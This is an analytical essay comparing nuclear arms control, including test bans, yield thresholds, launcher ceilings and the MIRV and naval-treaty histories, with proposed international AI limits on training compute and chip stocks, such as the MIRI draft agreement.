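# Qualitative and quantitative arms control as a frame for AI training caps and chip stock limits

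## Two kinds of arms limit and two kinds of AI limit

Arms control agreements restrict weapons in two broad ways. A *qualitative limit* restricts how good a weapon may become. For example, a ban on nuclear tests makes it hard for a state to find out whether a new warhead design works. A *quantitative limit* restricts how many weapons, such as missile launchers, a state may hold. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that was due to expire in February 2026, allowed each side 800 launchers and counted old and new ones equally.

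Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence include two similar limits. A *per-run training cap* bans any single training run that uses more than a stated amount of computation. A *chip stock limit* restricts the number of AI chips, or the total computing capacity, that a party may hold. The training cap seems to correspond to the test ban and the chip limit to the launcher ceiling, but this comparison depends on the distinction between the two kinds of arms limit, which is less clear than the examples suggest.

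Burns, in *Arms Control and Disarmament*, distinguishes between regulating the design of weapons and limiting the numbers of specific weapons. *How to control?*, a chapter of an online course from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, applies quantitative limits to the number of weapon systems or their subcomponents, and qualitative restrictions to their properties. A treaty can do both, as the Washington naval treaty of 1922 did when it fixed a 5:5:3 ratio of battleships and aircraft carriers between the United States, Britain and Japan and restricted the design of future ships. The political scientist Samuel Huntington built a theory of arms races on the same distinction.

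A test ban fits neither wording exactly, because it forbids an activity from which designers learn rather than regulating a design or a property. It still belongs with the qualitative limits because it holds back improvement. A qualitative limit therefore has to be defined slightly more broadly than in the textbook definition, as a limit on the improvement or performance of a weapon or system.

Some rules are both qualitative and quantitative. The Consortium's example of a qualitative restriction is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty used a property, range, to define a class of missiles, but it then set the permitted number in that class to zero, and the Consortium itself treats total elimination as a quantitative limit of zero. It is better to sort limits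 by what they leave a party free to do. A party under a launcher ceiling can still improve what it has, while a party under a test ban can still build more of the warheads it already understands. The INF Treaty allowed neither for missiles in the banned range.

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, instead classify arms control by the stage at which a rule applies. Non-proliferation treaties restrict access to the underlying technology. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions prohibit development, production and stockpiling. Treaties such as New START limit how many weapons countries possess, and a last group of rules governs use in war. This classification suits AI fairly well, because AI development also has stages, and a training cap applies to one of them. But the older distinction between qualitative and quantitative limits is still needed to compare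 a training cap with a test ban, because knowing that a rule applies at the development stage does not settle whether it slows improvement.

### A number in the rule and a number of things

The word "quantitative" has two meanings that conflict in AI governance. It can mean that a rule contains a number or that the rule restricts how many things exist.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a qualitative limit in numerical form. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, a kiloton being the explosive energy of a thousand tons of TNT. This restricted the size of each test, and through that the development of new high-yield warheads, but it did not limit how many warheads either side could own. A freeze on launchers at whatever level each side has reached is a quantitative limit, even though its text need not state a figure.

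Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) run into this ambiguity in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They cite the 150-kiloton limit as a precedent for "quantitative caps", meaning rules that state a number and so leave less room for dispute than verbal descriptions would. In the next sentence, they describe the treaty's purpose and effect as hindering, at least somewhat, the development of larger warheads. Both statements are correct, but they rely on different senses of "quantitative", and only the second bears on which kind of arms limit a training cap resembles.

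A cap on training computation has the same structure as the 150-kiloton rule. It sets a limit that applies to each run separately, and a party may conduct as many runs below that limit as it likes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that computation is a stand-in. They would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but nobody can confidently predict those before the system exists, whereas inspectors can define and measure computation. A training cap is therefore intended as a qualitative limit, but whether it works as one depends on how closely capability follows computation.

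### Training runs, chips and the arithmetic that joins them

A modern AI model consists largely of *parameters*, hundreds of billions to trillions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. A *training run* is a computation that adjusts those numbers to improve the model's performance on some task. *Pre-training* is the first and usually general stage, in which developers fit the model to very large datasets. *Post-training* is any later training of an existing model, including fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, which reinforces outputs that score well. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce output. The parameters stay fixed during inference, so the definition of training that Scher and colleagues use excludes prompting.

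The size of a training run is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. Each is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, and is usually given in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits). At 8-bit precision, the same chip performs about twice as many operations per second, but each is less precise.

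A single identity ties the two AI instruments together:

computation of a run = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of the peak rate that the chips achieve. They fall short of the peak because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. A training cap limits the left-hand side, while a chip stock limit applies to the first factor on the right or, if it counts total capacity, to the product of the first two.

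Scher and colleagues consider 16 H100s running at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. These chips carry out about 16 × 1.98×10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6×10^16 operations a second, so they need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Under the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s reach 10^24 in 28 hours. The time needed is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so about 130 H100s would reach 10^24 in three months.

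Training a frontier model takes far more chips than running it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that large-scale training needs thousands of chips with fast connections, while efficient inference needs dozens to low hundreds. Their inference figure is presumably higher because it covers serving many users economically, while Barnett's covers running one copy at all. On either figure, a developer who has finished a large training run owns enough hardware to run many copies of the model.

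### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed current proposal of this kind, a draft international agreement, in November 2025. MIRI regards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks, as a likely cause of human extinction. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until they can do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would run inspections.

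The draft sets three compute thresholds for training. It prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and it counts all further training of models that predate the agreement as post-training. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need advance approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. The technical body can authorize exceptions, even above the top threshold, for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

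| Threshold in the draft | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | approval and monitoring above this | 7.3 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | no post-training above this | 73 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | no training above this | 2 years | 28 hours |

*Times follow from the identity above, at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization.*

Developers had already trained models above the top threshold when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and they count between 50 and 100 existing models above 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The draft lets people keep using these models but forbids making new ones of that size or changing the old ones much. It also restricts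 research into better training methods, because a cap in FLOP does not limit *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date.

Under the chip rules, any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, hardware worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that its government has declared to the technical body. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party submits a register of these clusters that lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, along with any serial numbers it has. It updates the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

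The figure of 16 is the size of the largest chip cluster that the draft allows outside supervision. It does not limit a party's total stock, which may be a million H100s or ten million, as long as they sit in declared facilities and inspectors can verify how they are used. The chip rule is meant to make the training rule enforceable, and the drafters chose 16 partly with the training thresholds in mind, since a secret run to 10^24 FLOP would take two years on so few chips.

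The draft therefore registers and monitors the world's chips without reducing their number, and factories keep producing under supervision. One paragraph allows, but does not require, the coalition's Executive Council to limit the total annual production of AI chips. The limit is meant to prevent a build-up of capacity that would shorten *breakout time*, the time a party would need after abandoning the agreement to reach what the agreement had prevented. Its stated aim is also to leave room for replacing old chips and for modest expansion. Scher and colleagues considered closing the factories or destroying existing chips. They accept that this would lengthen breakout time but doubt that the gain is worth losing everything else the chips can do.

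A true chip stock limit, the nearest relative of New START's limit of 800 launchers, is the less developed of the two AI instruments. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement and verification measures in eight sources on international AI agreements. Only two of the eight, including the MIRI draft, propose caps on chip production, and the list of measures has no entry for a ceiling on the chips a party already holds. Because the paper catalogues means of enforcement, a stock ceiling written as a basic obligation could have fallen outside its scope. A stock limit would also have to cover a large number of chips. The paper cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

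### The hypothesis

The natural guess is that a per-run training cap restrains *frontier capability* and a chip stock limit restrains *deployment scale*. Frontier capability is what the most capable existing model can do, and deployment scale is how many copies of a model run at once and how much work they do. If both claims hold, the training cap is a qualitative limit, the chip stock limit is a quantitative one, and the experience of nuclear arms control carries over to each.

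This view has considerable merit. Every frontier model so far has come out of a large training run, and the MIRI draft would cap those runs without limiting the number of chips, so deployment of existing models could grow with the chip stock. Barnett describes the regime in the same terms, with training above the threshold prohibited and inference on existing systems permitted.

The identity already counts against the second claim, however. The chips that serve users can also train models, and a party with fewer chips needs more time for a training run of a given size. A stock limit therefore restrains training as well as deployment, by an amount that depends on how low the ceiling is and how long the party will wait. A launcher ceiling has no comparable effect on warhead design, because designing warheads does not require launchers. The first claim also has a weakness, because developers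 can raise a model's capabilities by letting it run for longer on a problem, as Barnett notes and as current "reasoning" models do. This computation is inference, which a training cap does not count.

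## How nuclear test limits slow the improvement of weapons

The comparison between a training cap and a test ban depends on test bans holding weapons back. They do, but only partly, because an explosive test gives a state confidence that a new design works, which is only one of the things it needs to field a warhead.

### What only an explosive test supplies

A modern thermonuclear warhead works in two stages. In the *primary*, chemical explosives squeeze a shell of plutonium until a fission chain reaction starts, and a little fusion fuel inside the shell boosts the reaction. Radiation from the primary then compresses the *secondary*, where fusion and more fission release most of the energy. The total energy released is the warhead's *yield*. Getting from an idea for such a device to a weapon in service takes roughly six steps:

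1. *Design.* Physicists choose the materials, shapes and masses of both stages.
2. *Calculation.* Computer programs simulate the explosion. They contain approximations, which designers adjust until the results match those of past tests.
3. *Non-nuclear experiments.* Engineers detonate the chemical explosives around a substitute metal and X-ray the implosion. In subcritical experiments they use real plutonium or uranium, but under conditions in which no chain reaction can sustain itself.
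4. *Explosive test.* A crew sets off the device, usually at the bottom of a deep shaft, and instruments measure the yield and the course of the reaction.
5. *Certification.* The weapons laboratory vouches to the armed forces that the design will deliver its yield after years of storage and the stress of flight.
6. *Production.* Factories make copies, and technicians take some apart at intervals to look for ageing.

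Only the explosive test shows both stages working together at full scale. The experiments in step three end before a chain reaction takes hold, and laser fusion experiments heat only a tiny pellet. Calculations can also be badly wrong. In 1954 American designers set off a device at Bikini Atoll that yielded 15 megatons (15,000 kilotons), more than double what they had expected.

A test ban keeps designers from making such discoveries, which makes new designs harder to certify. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a state under a ban can deploy weapons with confidence only if they fall within the range of designs it has already tested. It could still build a weapon outside that range, but its armed forces would have to rely on an untested design.

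Some designs did not need a test. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was a *gun-type* weapon, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Its designers trusted this simple mechanism enough to skip a full test, and they used the July 1945 test in New Mexico for the more difficult implosion design. An earlier report from the same council, published in 2002, concluded that inexperienced states might learn something from small hidden tests, but that those tests would not let them master weapons more advanced than the ones they could develop and deploy without testing.

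A test ban allows simulation as well as the production of proven designs. The US State Department reads the 1996 treaty as permitting computer modelling, laser fusion, research on the properties of plutonium and explosives, and subcritical experiments. These methods help most when designers can check their programs against many past tests. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 1,030 tests for the United States, 715 for the Soviet Union and 45 for China, so the three have very different amounts of knowledge to work from under the same ban.

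### The 1963 treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Public fear of radioactive fallout was a major reason for the treaty, and the concentration of radioactive particles in the air fell substantially afterwards.

Weapon development continued. Scoville (1977), in *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control*, argued that both superpowers moved their programmes underground and tested more often than before. Scoville, a former official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the treaty an environmental agreement rather than an arms control agreement. He blamed domestic politics, since President Kennedy had to permit extensive underground testing to win support for ratification.

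The Arms Control Association's yearly figures make it possible to check the claim about the rate. Worldwide, 550 of the 2,056 tests on its list took place before 1963 and 1,506 from 1963 onwards. For the two superpowers, the ten years on either side of 1963 compare as follows:

| | 1953–62 | 1964–73 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 268 | 389 |
| Soviet Union | 218 | 174 |
| Both | 486 | 563 |

*Sums of the Arms Control Association's yearly counts.*

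Scoville was right about the United States, which tested 45 percent more often in the second decade, but the Soviet Union tested about 20 percent less often. Their combined average rose from 49 tests a year to 56, but only because the first decade includes 1959 and 1960, when both countries observed a testing moratorium. Without those two years, the earlier average is 61. So the treaty did not clearly speed up testing or slow it much, and underground tests gave designers most of what they needed.

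The treaty did rule out tests of the very largest devices. The Soviet Union had exploded a 50-megaton bomb in the atmosphere in 1961, and no underground shaft could have contained a test of that size.

### The 1974 treaty and the largest warheads

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty came closer to limiting design because it capped the yield of each underground test at 150 kilotons. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in July 1974, but the cap took effect only on 31 March 1976, and weapon developers used the delay to conduct more large tests. By Scoville's count, the United States conducted three tests above 150 kilotons in the three years before the signing and 15 in the 20 months after it, a rise from one a year to nine. Scoville adds that advocates of testing cited the treaty to win extra money from Congress.

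Other limits that governments expected also led them to test before the limits took effect. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, the year the moratorium began, up from 32 the year before. France conducted six in 1995 and early 1996 and then signed the comprehensive test ban.

The evidence is weak for Scher and colleagues' claim that the cap at least somewhat hindered larger warheads, because American interest in such warheads had already faded. Only three of the roughly 70 tests that the United States carried out in the three years before the signing were high-yield. Wohlstetter (1974) points out that fusion technology, which many people had expected to produce ever bigger bombs, also made medium- and low-yield bombs smaller, lighter and cheaper, so they fitted on missiles.

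Better guidance also reduced the need for high yields. The radius within which a blast destroys a given target grows only with the cube root of the yield, so a warhead that lands twice as close needs one eighth of the yield. Against a hardened target, a 150-kiloton warhead does about as much as a 1.2-megaton warhead that misses by twice the distance. The cap did not end work on large weapons, since the United States brought the B83, a bomb of about 1.2 megatons, into service in 1983.

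The best evidence for the MIRI claim is that developers hurried to conduct 15 high-yield tests before the deadline, which they are unlikely to have done if they had no use for them. The cap therefore probably hindered designers at the highest yields, and "at least somewhat" is a fair description. But the move to smaller warheads began before the cap and had other causes.

The cap had no visible effect on the number of tests. The United States conducted 22 in 1975 and 20 in 1977, and the Soviet Union conducted 19 and 24 in the same years.

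The treaty's 150-kiloton limit also did not prevent disputes, though Scher and colleagues expect fewer disputes to be one advantage of numerical limits. The limit was clear, but the two sides could not agree on how to tell whether a particular explosion had exceeded it. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, which could be distorted by the rock they passed through. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* describes this "path bias". As Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts, the treaty was still stuck in the US Senate during the Reagan administration amid arguments over Soviet cheating. The Soviet Union ratified it only in 1990.

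### The 1996 treaty and weapons without tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its size or location. It has never entered into force, so restraint since the 1990s has come from national moratoria and the expectation that signatories will respect the treaty anyway. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996.

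The argument that test limits don't slow the improvement of weapons rests mainly on what the nuclear powers have achieved without testing. The United States replaced testing with *stockpile stewardship*, a programme of inspection, refurbishment, simulation and non-nuclear experiments. After nearly two decades, the National Research Council judged the country better placed than ever to maintain a safe and effective stockpile without testing. It also found that the established nuclear powers had kept their weapons programmes going and could probably modify warheads within the range of their test experience. Russia and China had modernized their arsenals under the testing moratorium.

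Most of this evidence concerns maintenance, however, and keeping old warheads working does not show that a state can field a new kind. The council made the same distinction, saying that if the United States came to need weapon types it had never tested, it could withdraw under the treaty's supreme national interest clause.

France did want new warheads, but the test ban limited the designs it could use. Its 2008 defence white paper explained that without tests, France could not guarantee that it could make even identical replacements for its ageing warheads. The new warheads would therefore follow a "robust warhead" concept, which French designers had validated in the 1995 test series. France got a new warhead under the ban, but only because it had settled the basic design while it could still test.

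The modernization that the council describes in Russia and China also largely involved missiles and submarines. Russia was replacing Soviet-era missiles with the Topol-M, which it designed to perform better against missile defences. China was moving from liquid-fuelled missiles at fixed sites towards mobile solid-fuelled ones, which are harder to find and destroy. A test ban restricts none of this, so both countries could make their nuclear forces considerably more capable while their warhead designers stayed close to designs they had already tested.

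### Limits on missile flight tests

Missiles are also tested, and some scientists wanted to restrict those tests for the same reason. The chemist George Kistiakowsky and the physicist Herbert York argued in *Science* in 1974 that limits on testing could slow the strategic arms race. As President Eisenhower's science adviser, Kistiakowsky had already studied a ban on missile flight tests. Lay (1960) sent that study to the National Security Council in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*.

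The study focused mainly on accuracy. It measured the danger to American missile sites by the *exchange ratio*, the number of missiles an attacker must fire to destroy one site. For hardened sites, this ratio varies roughly with the square of the typical miss distance. An attacker that needs 400 missiles to destroy 100 sites would need only about 100 if flight tests helped its engineers halve the miss distance. This improvement in quality has the same effect as adding 300 missiles, and a flight-test ban would have made it much harder.

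Kistiakowsky did not recommend a ban. His study was unable to determine whether one would leave the United States better or worse off, and three difficulties stood out:

- *Timing.* A ban before 1963 would have prevented the "confident operational development" of the submarine-launched Polaris and the mobile Minuteman, both of which were hard for an enemy to destroy and so made a surprise attack less attractive. After 1963, further testing would mainly have improved guidance, which had the opposite effect.
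- *Monitoring.* A launch need leave no evidence behind, so inspectors could not confirm it by visiting the site later. Radar could catch the flight itself, but covering the Soviet bloc would take about 15 radars, four or five of them on communist territory, and worldwide coverage would take about 100. Engine firings on the ground would escape detection, so the study advised against banning them.
- *Leakage from space programmes.* Space rockets and ballistic missiles share much of their technology. Inspection and controls could slow the flow of knowledge from one to the other but could not stop it.

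The idea came up again with MIRVs, missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. Scientific American's *The Limitation of Strategic Arms* (1970) argued that an early ban on MIRV tests would greatly improve the prospects of the arms talks then under way. A test ban was attractive partly because satellites and radars can watch a flight test, whereas an inspector has to look inside the nose of a missile in its silo to count the warheads. Potter (1977) describes this argument and rejects as a myth the claim that the chance for a verifiable ban had passed once the American tests were complete. By 1977, as Scoville records, both superpowers had tested and deployed MIRVs.

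The case for test limits is therefore strongest where designers cannot predict performance and have no old tests to rely on. It is weaker where a state can improve another part of the weapon or get the same knowledge from a permitted activity. How much improvements matter also depends on what the weapons are for. Rathjens, writing about limits on military research, notes that marginal improvements can give a substantial advantage to a side that expects to fight a war. They matter much less if the weapons exist only to deter a major attack.

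### Nuclear testing in late 2026

No country has announced a nuclear explosion since North Korea's test of September 2017. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications of the CTBT. To enter into force, the treaty needs ratification by 44 listed states that have nuclear weapons or the potential to build them, and nine of these are not parties. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. *30 years later* (2026), from IPPNW, a physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, nevertheless describes the treaty as functioning and all signatories as compliant.

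The US government disputes that. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the order was ambiguous, because the Department of War does not test nuclear weapons and the Department of Energy already runs many kinds of non-explosive test.

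In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave it a more definite meaning. He said that the United States was prepared to match secret low-yield tests by China and Russia, but ruled out a return to multi-megaton atmospheric explosions (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). His main evidence of Chinese testing was a magnitude 2.75 seismic event on 22 June 2020, which he attributed to an explosion muffled by a large underground cavity. China called the American allegations lies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence of a test. The organization that monitors the treaty detected nothing resembling a test, but it can only observe explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

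If such tests took place, their value to China is uncertain. Yeaw holds that explosions too small to detect still give a nuclear state useful knowledge. In its 2002 report, the National Research Council also concluded that Russia and China could get useful results from hidden low-yield tests, but it expected these to add little to the threat the two countries already posed. Russia and China could learn more from a return to full-scale testing. The experts Losey (2025) consulted for *Experts* agreed that other countries would follow if the United States resumed such tests, which would give them a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has conducted more than 20 times as many tests as China, so renewed testing by both could shrink its lead.

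In March, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that the US government had not settled on any testing programme, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). He said that it had not discussed atmospheric tests, but he did not rule out underground ones. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada, in what it described as a non-nuclear experiment to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment to the kind of muffled test that American officials accuse China of conducting.

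## How numerical ceilings limit arsenals and redirect competition

To set up a numerical ceiling, the parties declare what they hold, agree on a unit such as a ton of warship or a missile launcher, and fix a number. Any party above the number gets rid of the excess in a way the others can check. Under the nuclear treaties of the 1990s, crews blew up missile silos and cut up bombers, leaving the pieces in the open for satellites to photograph.

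The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* lists New START's three ceilings. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, and could own up to 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. The limit of 800 was meant to prevent breakout, in which a side with hundreds of spare launchers quickly expands its force.

Some ceilings are set without declarations or cuts. The first US–Soviet limit on offensive missiles was the Interim Agreement of 1972, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced it. It stopped both sides from starting to build new land-based launchers and capped those on submarines. The Soviet delegation did not declare its holdings, so the Americans relied on their own intelligence. The agreement froze launchers at roughly the existing level, so neither side had to cut its force.

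A numerical ceiling usually doesn't restrict improvements to the weapons themselves, so a state that can have only so many launchers has a reason to get more out of each one. The money and engineers that would have gone into extra launchers may go into better missiles, which can cancel much of what the ceiling achieves. The best-known example is the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile deliver warheads to several targets.

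### More warheads on the same number of missiles

A missile with MIRVs carries a small steerable stage that releases its warheads one after another, each on course for a different target. The United States first flight-tested such missiles in August 1968. It began deploying the land-based Minuteman III, with three warheads, in 1970 and the submarine-launched Poseidon, with about ten, in 1971. American planners wanted to overwhelm Soviet missile defences and cover more targets without buying more missiles.

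The SALT negotiators discussed a ban on MIRVs in 1970 but agreed on no limit. Each government's proposal favoured its own side. The United States proposed banning both tests and deployment, with on-site inspections, which would have stopped the Soviet Union before its first MIRV test. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests, which would have let its engineers catch up.

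SALT I therefore froze the number of launchers but did not limit warheads. The companion Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each side to two missile-defence sites, which removed much of the original reason for MIRVs, but both countries kept deploying them. According to *The Limits of Arm Control* (Asman, 1983), a Heritage Foundation paper hostile to SALT, the Soviet Union began replacing its single-warhead SS-9 and SS-11 missiles in 1974–75. The SS-9 gave way to the SS-18, which carried eight to ten warheads, and the SS-11 to the SS-17, which carried four, and the SS-19, which carried six.

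| | Launchers, 1972 | Launchers, 1979 | Warheads before MIRVs | Warheads, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,710 | 1,710 | 1,710 | about 7,300 |
| Soviet Union | 2,358 | 2,348 | about 2,360 | about 5,700 |

*Launchers are those for long-range missiles on land and on submarines, and the Soviet figure for 1972 includes some under construction. Warheads are separately aimed ones, without bombers. The 1979 totals assume three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman IIIs and ten on each of 496 Poseidons, and for the Soviet Union an average of six on 608 land-based missiles and three on 144 submarine missiles. All other missiles count as one.*

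The number of launchers barely changed, but missile warheads more than quadrupled in the United States and more than doubled in the Soviet Union. MIRVs also made a first strike more attractive. Before them, an attacker needed at least one missile for every silo it wanted to destroy. A missile with ten warheads can destroy up to five silos, even with two warheads aimed at each.

### The Vladivostok ceilings

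President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of the next treaty at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have 2,400 missiles and bombers through 1985, and up to 1,320 of these could carry MIRVs. Firmage and Henry, in *Vladivostok and Beyond*, welcomed the overall ceiling but objected that it did not limit the size, accuracy or warhead numbers of the 1,320. They found one indirect restraint on quality, which was that once a side had tested a missile with several warheads, every missile of that type would count towards the 1,320.

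This restraint was weak because the total number of warheads still depended on how many each missile carried. If the other 1,080 missiles and bombers had one warhead each, a force that complied with the ceilings would have 5,040 warheads with three on every MIRVed missile, and 14,280 with ten on each.

Firmage and Henry predicted that the Soviet Union could go from 1,410 warheads on its land-based missiles to 6,700 or more by 1985. They were close, as it had about 6,420 warheads on 1,398 land-based missiles in the mid-1980s. Of those missiles, 818 carried MIRVs. The 1979 SALT II treaty, which grew out of the Vladivostok outline, allowed 820 land-based missiles with MIRVs.

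Firmage and Henry proposed slowing MIRV development by limiting missile tests and freezing the size of missiles. They also wanted to phase out land-based missiles, which would have removed both the silos an attacker would aim at and the most accurate weapons for attacking them. SALT II was more modest and closed part of the gap with another numerical limit, capping warheads at ten on a land-based missile and fourteen on a submarine missile.

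### Battleships and cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which restricted both numbers and design, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan 315,000. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a calibre above 16 inches. If every ship were the maximum size, the United States and Britain could each have 15 and Japan nine. The limit per ship stopped navies from using their tonnage on a few much larger ships.

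This worked for battleships for about 15 years. The United States gave up 13 of the 15 battleships and battlecruisers it was building. Apart from two British ships that the treaty expressly permitted, the three navies started no new battleships until 1937, after Japan had left the treaty system.

For cruisers, the treaty capped size at 10,000 tons and guns at 8 inches but set no limit on how many a navy could build. Most cruisers of the First World War had displaced between 3,000 and 6,000 tons and carried guns of around 6 inches. After 1922 the American, British and Japanese navies all built cruisers close to the new maximum, and a conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on how many each should have. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 allowed 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan.

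Competition then moved to cruisers with smaller guns. The London treaty capped their total tonnage too, but it did not limit the number of guns per ship. Japan designed the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and the United States replied with the Brooklyn class, which had fifteen 6-inch guns. Japan replaced the Mogamis' guns with 8-inch ones after the treaties lapsed.

Before the Washington treaty, Britain already had a few cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns, and the negotiators set the limit high enough to let it keep them. But it is hard to explain without the treaty why three navies with different needs all built to the same tonnage and calibre.

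Measured in tons, however, much of the effort saved on battleships did not move into cruisers. The London treaty allowed the three navies a combined 435,000 tons or so of cruisers with 8-inch guns. At the start of the Washington conference, the United States alone had offered to scrap about 846,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers.

### Reductions under START I and New START

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, counted warheads as well as the missiles and bombers that carried them. Each warhead added to a missile counted against a side's allowance, so MIRVs no longer offered a way around the ceiling. The treaty also cut the Soviet Union's heaviest missiles, the SS-18s, from 308 to 154. New START set lower limits, which both sides had to meet by February 2018.

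| | Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I, warheads, 1990 to 2001 | 6,000 | 10,563 → 5,949 | 10,271 → 5,518 |
| START I, missiles and bombers, 1990 to 2001 | 1,600 | 2,246 → 1,238 | 2,500 → 1,136 |
| New START, deployed warheads, 2011 to 2018 | 1,550 | 1,800 → 1,350 | 1,537 → 1,444 |
| New START, deployed missiles and bombers, 2011 to 2018 | 700 | 882 → 652 | 521 → 527 |

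*Figures as the governments declared them under each treaty's counting rules.*

Under START I, each side cut its warheads by around 45 percent, partly because the Cold War was ending. Edelman, a former US defence official writing for CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, argues that once the superpowers' ideological rivalry had ended, it became relatively easy to agree on caps and then on cuts. In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would reduce its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, six months before the Moscow Treaty set the same range for the United States and Russia.

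New START required much more of the United States than of Russia, which was already below the limits on deployed warheads and launchers when the treaty took effect in 2011. Russia then built up to 1,796 deployed warheads in September 2016 and cut back to 1,444 by the deadline. This rise and fall is better evidence that the ceiling mattered than the small net reduction, because Russia evidently had a use for more warheads but still removed them.

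The ceiling also held fairly well after inspections stopped. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and ended its data exchanges, and the United States responded in kind. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though the department thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024.

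However, the reductions were easy to reverse. New START did not limit stored warheads, so both sides could comply by taking warheads off missiles and putting them in storage. The United States also kept 50 empty silos in working order and disabled four launch tubes on each missile submarine without removing them. The treaty also counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever it carried. Edelman says this let both sides hold more weapons than the limit of 1,550 suggests.

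### How much the ceilings redirected

SALT I could not have caused the American MIRV programme, because the United States tested MIRVs 15 months before the talks began and deployed them two years before the freeze. It had also stopped adding land-based launchers by 1967, when its force reached the 1,054 that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara considered enough. So the United States had already chosen, without a treaty, to improve its missiles rather than add more.

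The Soviet case is less clear. The Soviet Union had only a few hundred land-based long-range missiles in 1965 and about 1,500 in 1972, so the freeze may have stopped real growth. Asman writes that the Soviet Union modernized its missiles "instead of" building more launchers. He quotes a former SALT negotiator, William Van Cleave, who told the Senate that the agreement had "encouraged" new missiles, better accuracy and multiple warheads. But Asman doubts that the Soviet Union would have upgraded its forces more without SALT. He thinks only that the mix of weapons might have been different, so SALT may have redirected some Soviet effort without changing the overall threat much.

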